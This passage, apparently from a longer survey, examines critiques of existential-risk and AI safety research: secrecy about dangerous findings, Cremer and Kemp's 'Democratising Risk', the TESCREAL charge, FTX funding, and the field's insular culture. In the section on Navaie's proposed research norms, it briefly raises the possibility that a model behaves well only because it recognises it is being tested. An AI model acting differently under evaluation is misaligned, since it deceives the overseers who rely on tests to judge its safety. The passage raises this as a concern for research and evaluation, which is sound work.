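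Withholding a finding also keeps it from the people most likely to notice that it is wrong. A journal can show a confidential manuscript to two or three referees, but readers find many errors only after publication. Tegmark and Bostrom could find the gap in the safety argument for particle colliders because the physicists had published the argument. The people who judge a secret warning are usually those who already believe in the danger, or people they trust. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when it seems most justified, because the number in the left-hand column of the table is the one that most needs criticism.

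Outsiders can't easily tell whether a researcher is withholding information to protect the public or to avoid embarrassment. The disease specialists Manheim questioned refused to let him quote them because they wanted to protect their reputations. A researcher with a weak argument could also call it too dangerous to share. A few skeptical experts could catch some of these cases by reading the material in confidence and publishing their verdict, provided someone other than the researcher chose the experts.

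The scientists who warned of mirror bacteria reached a reasonable compromise by checking their argument privately and then publishing it for critics to challenge. They could do this because nobody could yet make the organism. Someone who discovers a danger that a competent laboratory could create within a month will not have that option.

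## Disputes over values, money and membership

Researchers who estimate the odds of extinction and decide which findings are too dangerous to publish are asking everyone else to trust their judgement. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Cambridge centre for existential risk, argued that much of this judgement rested on values few others share. In *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), they called the study of global catastrophes vital but said that existing methods were "not yet fit for purpose".

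### The "techno-utopian approach"

Cremer and Kemp call the field's founding outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism and the utilitarian aim of maximising total well-being, the views behind Bostrom's early papers, with strong longtermism, which holds that an action's effects on the far future can outweigh its effects on anyone now alive. Someone who accepts all three will see a universe full of enhanced or simulated people as the best possible outcome. Cremer and Kemp are describing a general type, as people do when they talk about capitalism even though capitalist countries differ, and they don't claim that everyone in the field believes all of this.

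Their main complaint is that Bostrom built these values into the definition of existential risk. In a 2013 paper he counted it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reached "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. The table applies this definition to four possible futures.

| Future | Does our species die out? | Existential catastrophe, by the 2013 definition? |
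|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war kills everyone | Yes | Yes |
| People live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology | No | Yes |
| Enhanced descendants replace our species and flourish | Yes | No |
| A pandemic kills a quarter of humanity, and civilisation recovers fully | No | No |

Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would put the second future in the same class as the first, though they had little direct evidence of public opinion. They cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90 percent of respondents were men. They acknowledge that a rare view can still be correct, but they think it is risky to rely on only one view when nobody knows which is right.

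Ord's later definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, leaves open what that potential is. He proposes making humanity safe first and then holding a "Long Reflection" on what it should aim for. Cremer and Kemp object that we can't tell whether our potential is safe until we know what it consists of. A transhumanist thinks slower technological progress threatens that potential, while someone else may think faster progress does.

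This objection is strongest against the parts of the definition that cover stagnation and dystopia. It matters less for engineered pandemics or runaway machines, since hardly anyone, whatever their values, wants those to kill everybody. Cremer and Kemp accept that most people can agree that extinction is bad, and they suggest studying its causes separately from the question of which future would be best.

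The choice of values also affects how much it is worth spending on a precaution. In one of Bostrom's calculations, there is a 1 percent chance that the future could contain 10⁵⁴ lives. Lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then save 10³² lives on average, which brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging. The usual answer is that the danger from AI isn't tiny, but Cremer and Kemp point out that this answer doesn't settle which improbable dangers to ignore.

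### When the remedy is a danger too

Frightened governments often take emergency powers and keep them, which Cremer and Kemp call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The threat of nuclear war had earlier led it to give the president sole authority to order a launch and to impose secrecy around its nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died when leaders used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. They fear that the threat of extinction would give governments an even better excuse to take such powers.

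Cremer and Kemp's main example is Bostrom's 2019 paper on technologies that could make civilisation vulnerable. It describes a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials watch for anyone building a weapon that could destroy the world. Some readers took this as a thought experiment. Cremer and Kemp answer that the paper appeared in a policy journal with a box listing policy implications, and that Bostrom presented the idea in a talk with more than 2.5 million views.

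These critics would prefer to stop building the dangerous technologies. In 2021 they complained that people in the field accepted stopping some biological experiments but dismissed the idea for AI, perhaps because AI was central to the future they wanted. That criticism is now out of date. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in AI training in 2023, and other groups that worry about extinction have since gone further. Many people in these groups still hold much the same philosophy, so it can't have dictated their earlier policy.

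But a halt may also require force. The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, defends Eliezer Yudkowsky's support for a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing advanced AI, even nuclear-armed ones. Suppose a strike carried a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war killing 2 billion people, or 20 million expected deaths. If it removed a 0.1 percent chance of AI killing all 8 billion, it would save 8 million lives on average and do more harm than good. If it removed a 5 percent chance, it would save 400 million. The case for drastic measures therefore depends on the probabilities that experts and superforecasters could not agree on.

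Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to help make such choices. Assemblies would discuss which risks are worth taking, and recommendations from the field would need wider approval before governments acted on them. They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions, learn from disaster science and recruit colleagues with more varied backgrounds. They cite mathematical work suggesting that a varied group can solve problems better than a group of the most able individuals.

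Supporters of citizens' assemblies expect citizens to be more cautious than governments. But caution about one danger can increase another. Some people complain, for example, that the public is too afraid of nuclear power, which could replace fossil fuels. Assemblies also can't include future generations, although experts have no better way of consulting them.

### Twenty-eight drafts

In a forum post titled *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (EA stands for effective altruism), Cremer described how the paper came to be published. The published version was the twenty-eighth, and more than 20 people had reviewed the paper. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some reviewers had tried to prevent publication, mostly because they feared offending donors. Senior scholars told them privately that people who criticised central figures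 might lose their funding from Open Philanthropy and similar sources. Cremer said she didn't know whether that fear was justified. Other effective altruists reviewed the paper fairly, and many privately thanked Cremer and Kemp for saying what they would not dare to say themselves.

Funders replied in the comments. One said such criticism would not be "a black mark" in any of their funding decisions. Another wrote that whoever had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds, a grant-making body, offered to consider paying for more critiques. These assurances are welcome, but a junior researcher can still fear a funder who would never retaliate. Caviola and colleagues found a similar reluctance among people who only imagined warning of a disaster.

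Several readers blamed the paper itself for its reception. One called it "poorly argued", said it tried to cover too much, and complained that it ignored the case for differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Cremer had reported that the more strongly reviewers identified with effective altruism, the worse they reacted. This is hard to interpret because she and Kemp had chosen about half of the reviewers for their likely scepticism. Publishing the reviews without names would have let outsiders judge how fair they were.

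The commenters also disagreed about how a funder should treat its critics. One argued that researchers who keep making bad arguments should eventually lose their funding. Another thought funders should never require researchers to share their views. Both positions are reasonable, but they are hard to combine when the people judging an argument's quality hold the beliefs being criticized.

### The charge of eugenics

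Torres, who wrote the history of the field's three waves with Beard, later made a harsher criticism with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on the harms of AI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Rationalism here means a community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to improve how people reason.

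Eugenicists wanted to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children, and in several countries they helped bring about forced sterilisation. Eugenics has a historical link to transhumanism through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and later became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, summarises the argument that the wish to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) grew out of the eugenic tradition. Gebru and Torres say that racism, ableism and other old prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" helps it avoid accountability. The 1996 email for which Bostrom apologised gave critics an obvious example. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on racism against Black people in AI safety, repeats the charge.

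In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres argued that profit explains at most about half of the race to build AGI. Founders of DeepMind had belonged to these circles before they started the company. Torres also objected to longtermists' use of "humanity" to include our descendants of any kind, which means our species could disappear without "human extinction" as they define it. The third future in the table above is an example. Most people who hear a longtermist promise to prevent extinction won't realise that the promise allows this.

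Torres's claim that we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI without these ideologies is less convincing. Turing and Good were discussing such machines decades before effective altruism or longtermism existed. Atomic scientists and others who had no interest in creating a new species also contributed a great deal to the wider field.

Even if the field's ideas could be traced fully to eugenics, that would not show that its warnings are false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation. Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, did much to establish the standard 5 percent test of significance. Scientists who reject eugenics still use these methods, because they work or fail regardless of who invented them. Whether an AI system could escape human control likewise depends on how such systems behave.

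Many members of the field also reject the views on the list. Brennan notes that the label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delaying AI will cost lives. Beard and Torres write in their own history that plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Torres concedes that many people at AI companies don't share these visions or don't know about them. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, based on 17 interviews, found more opposition to the standard views on AI risk than its author had expected.

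Brennan grants that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share even when they disagree, much as "liberal democracy" describes what Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan goes too far in saying that the dispute with Torres is about facts and that philosophy hardly matters, because two people who agree on every fact could still spend their money very differently. For example, Ord puts the chance of climate change causing human extinction at about one in a thousand. Counting only people alive today, that is 8 million expected deaths, which a government could weigh against deaths from malaria. Counting 10⁵⁴ future lives makes the expected loss so large that the comparison is pointless.

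### FTX and the field's donors

Most of the field's money comes from a few very rich people. According to Cremer and Kemp, by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had granted $196 million for work on AI risks, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other global catastrophic risks. Some of this went to projects that had little to do with extinction. Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna.

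For a few months in 2022 the field seemed to have a second large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who owned much of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up a Future Fund that supported organisations, media projects and individual researchers. Some of its grants freed computer science professors from teaching for a semester. That September it offered prizes of up to 1.5 million dollars for arguments that would substantially change its views on AI.

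FTX went bankrupt in November. The fund's staff resigned, warning that they probably could not honour many of their grants. People who had already received money risked having to return it, because Bankman-Fried had taken billions from customers. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, later agreed to repay about 27 million dollars. In 2024 a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

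The collapse also damaged trust within the movement. A day after the bankruptcy, a forum user called for an independent investigator to find out whether leading effective altruists had known about the fraud. Some members recalled that a comment giving reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried had received so many negative votes that its author deleted it. In *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer described existential-risk research as "funded, populated, and driven by EAs". Brennan replies that every large movement includes some criminals and that effective altruists condemned this one. That is a fair defence of the members' morals, but people who specialised in unlikely disasters had still come to depend on one man's cryptocurrency business.

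Cremer wanted to break up the largest funders, protect whistleblowers and give ordinary members more control over grants. The main practical difficulty is that the community "does not own its donors' money", to quote the title of a rebuttal linked in the notes to an interview by the podcast Critiques of EA (2023). A donor who loses control of a fund can stop giving. Having more donors would help, but reforming the rules cannot create them.

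In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* still named Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn among AI safety's most influential donors. Moskovitz gives through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Some of the money has moved from research to publicity. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to produce material about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British non-profit, paid for one YouTube video that drew 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many as all the videos on ControlAI's own channel received in 2025 and early 2026.

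Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in Anthropic. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and others say the rules AI safety groups want would favour Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, worries that some advocates are too close to AI companies to propose anything that would hurt them. The investments make both suspicions reasonable, but some groups in the movement want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, which would hurt Anthropic too. A better test would be whether people who take money from Anthropic's investors criticise the company as readily as people who don't.

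### Forums, prizes and missing disclosures

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied AI safety as an epistemic community through four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was about to give an already close-knit group much more influence.

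The team found that building a community and producing knowledge reinforced each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and takes a job at a technology company to reduce the risks from AI. In the evenings the student reads safety papers that other members post on a forum. The same community has then shaped the student's worries, choice of career and idea of good evidence. The community also influences journalists and governments, because its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

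Some people join this network without realizing it. Ahmed said that professors who took FTX money often saw it as just another grant. Others told her they disagreed with some of effective altruism's ideas but liked the community. She and her colleagues also saw forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection to the movement. When she presented the work at Princeton, someone asked whether researchers disclosed their funding, as they would with money from a tobacco company. Ahmed thought the community tended to do the opposite. Disclosure would take almost no effort and would let readers make up their own minds.

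But the study did not examine other research communities in depth. Most sciences recruit students, and many have prizes and tight circles of friends, so we can't tell from it whether AI safety is unusually closed. Critics of AI safety can be close-knit too. Ahmed's paper and the one by Gebru and Torres appeared in the same special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The editors told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about the AI community, so they arranged a "supportive" peer review in which the contributors reviewed one another. The editors may have been right that ordinary review was unfair to critics, but AI safety researchers could give the same reason for relying on their own forums.

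*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers to compare AI safety with AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms such as discrimination. It found that researchers were linked mostly to others in their own field. The two fields are divided partly over what "safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple definition of AI safety as any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, which would include much of AI ethics. They argue that people in AI safety often talk about their field in ways that conflict with this definition.

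### A code for alignment research

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes changing what researchers must show rather than who does the research. Navaie starts from the difference between showing that a system can do something and showing that it will never do something terrible. A model that behaves well in 99.9 percent of tests performs well on average, but for safety the other 0.1 percent matters most. A model might also behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested.

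The proposed code has eight principles, including independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. Reviewers would score papers on three levels. Four levels of disclosure would let researchers protect dangerous or commercially sensitive details while showing enough for others to check the claim. The code would not certify any AI system as safe.

Navaie tested some of the underlying criteria on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. He scored the papers alone, and ten are too few to give a reliable percentage. The lack of independent checks is also partly inevitable, because other researchers can seldom replicate a finding before it is published. It would be more useful to check two years later whether anyone had tried to replicate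 the findings.

This proposal has an advantage over the reforms in "Democratising Risk": people can follow it without giving up any moral or political belief. It could catch a false claim about a model's behaviour, whoever made it. But it would do little about which questions researchers ask, and companies may hesitate to adopt it if their rivals don't.

### Did effective altruism help or narrow the field?

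Ties to effective altruism have helped in some cases. Staff at Open Philanthropy asked whether mirror bacteria might be dangerous while other funders were paying people to build them. The movement also supported work on AI alignment when most machine-learning researchers ignored the subject. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers escaped some of academia's problems by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths.

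Evidence that the ties narrowed the field is harder to interpret. Jehn and colleagues found few papers on nuclear war in their review, but this might reflect a sensible division of labour, since effective altruists look for neglected problems and nuclear war already had its own experts. The gap would look more like a blind spot if effective altruists kept overlooking a danger after its specialists had lost their funding.

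Successes alone don't show that the community judges dangers well, because a group that worries about many dangers will sometimes be early about a real one. A fair test would need a list of every danger the community had promoted or dismissed, written down before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers could then compare its record with that of outsiders who knew the subjects equally well. The 2022 forecasting tournament was a start, but the accuracy of its short-range forecasts did not show whose views on extinction risk to trust.

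The FTX collapse offers another kind of evidence, because it cut funding for many people at once for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. If most of them kept working on the same subjects, the money had probably not created their interest. If they changed subjects as soon as it ran out, donors had shaped the field more than its arguments had. Other donors with similar views rescued some projects, so a study would have to count those separately.

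A foundation could also run an experiment in which its usual advisers choose some projects, outside specialists choose others, and judges rate the results without knowing who picked them. If 10 percent of one group's projects and 20 percent of the other's produced something important, the foundation would need about 200 projects from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 50,000 dollars each, the 400 projects would cost 20 million dollars, about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy had spent on risks from AI by the end of 2021.
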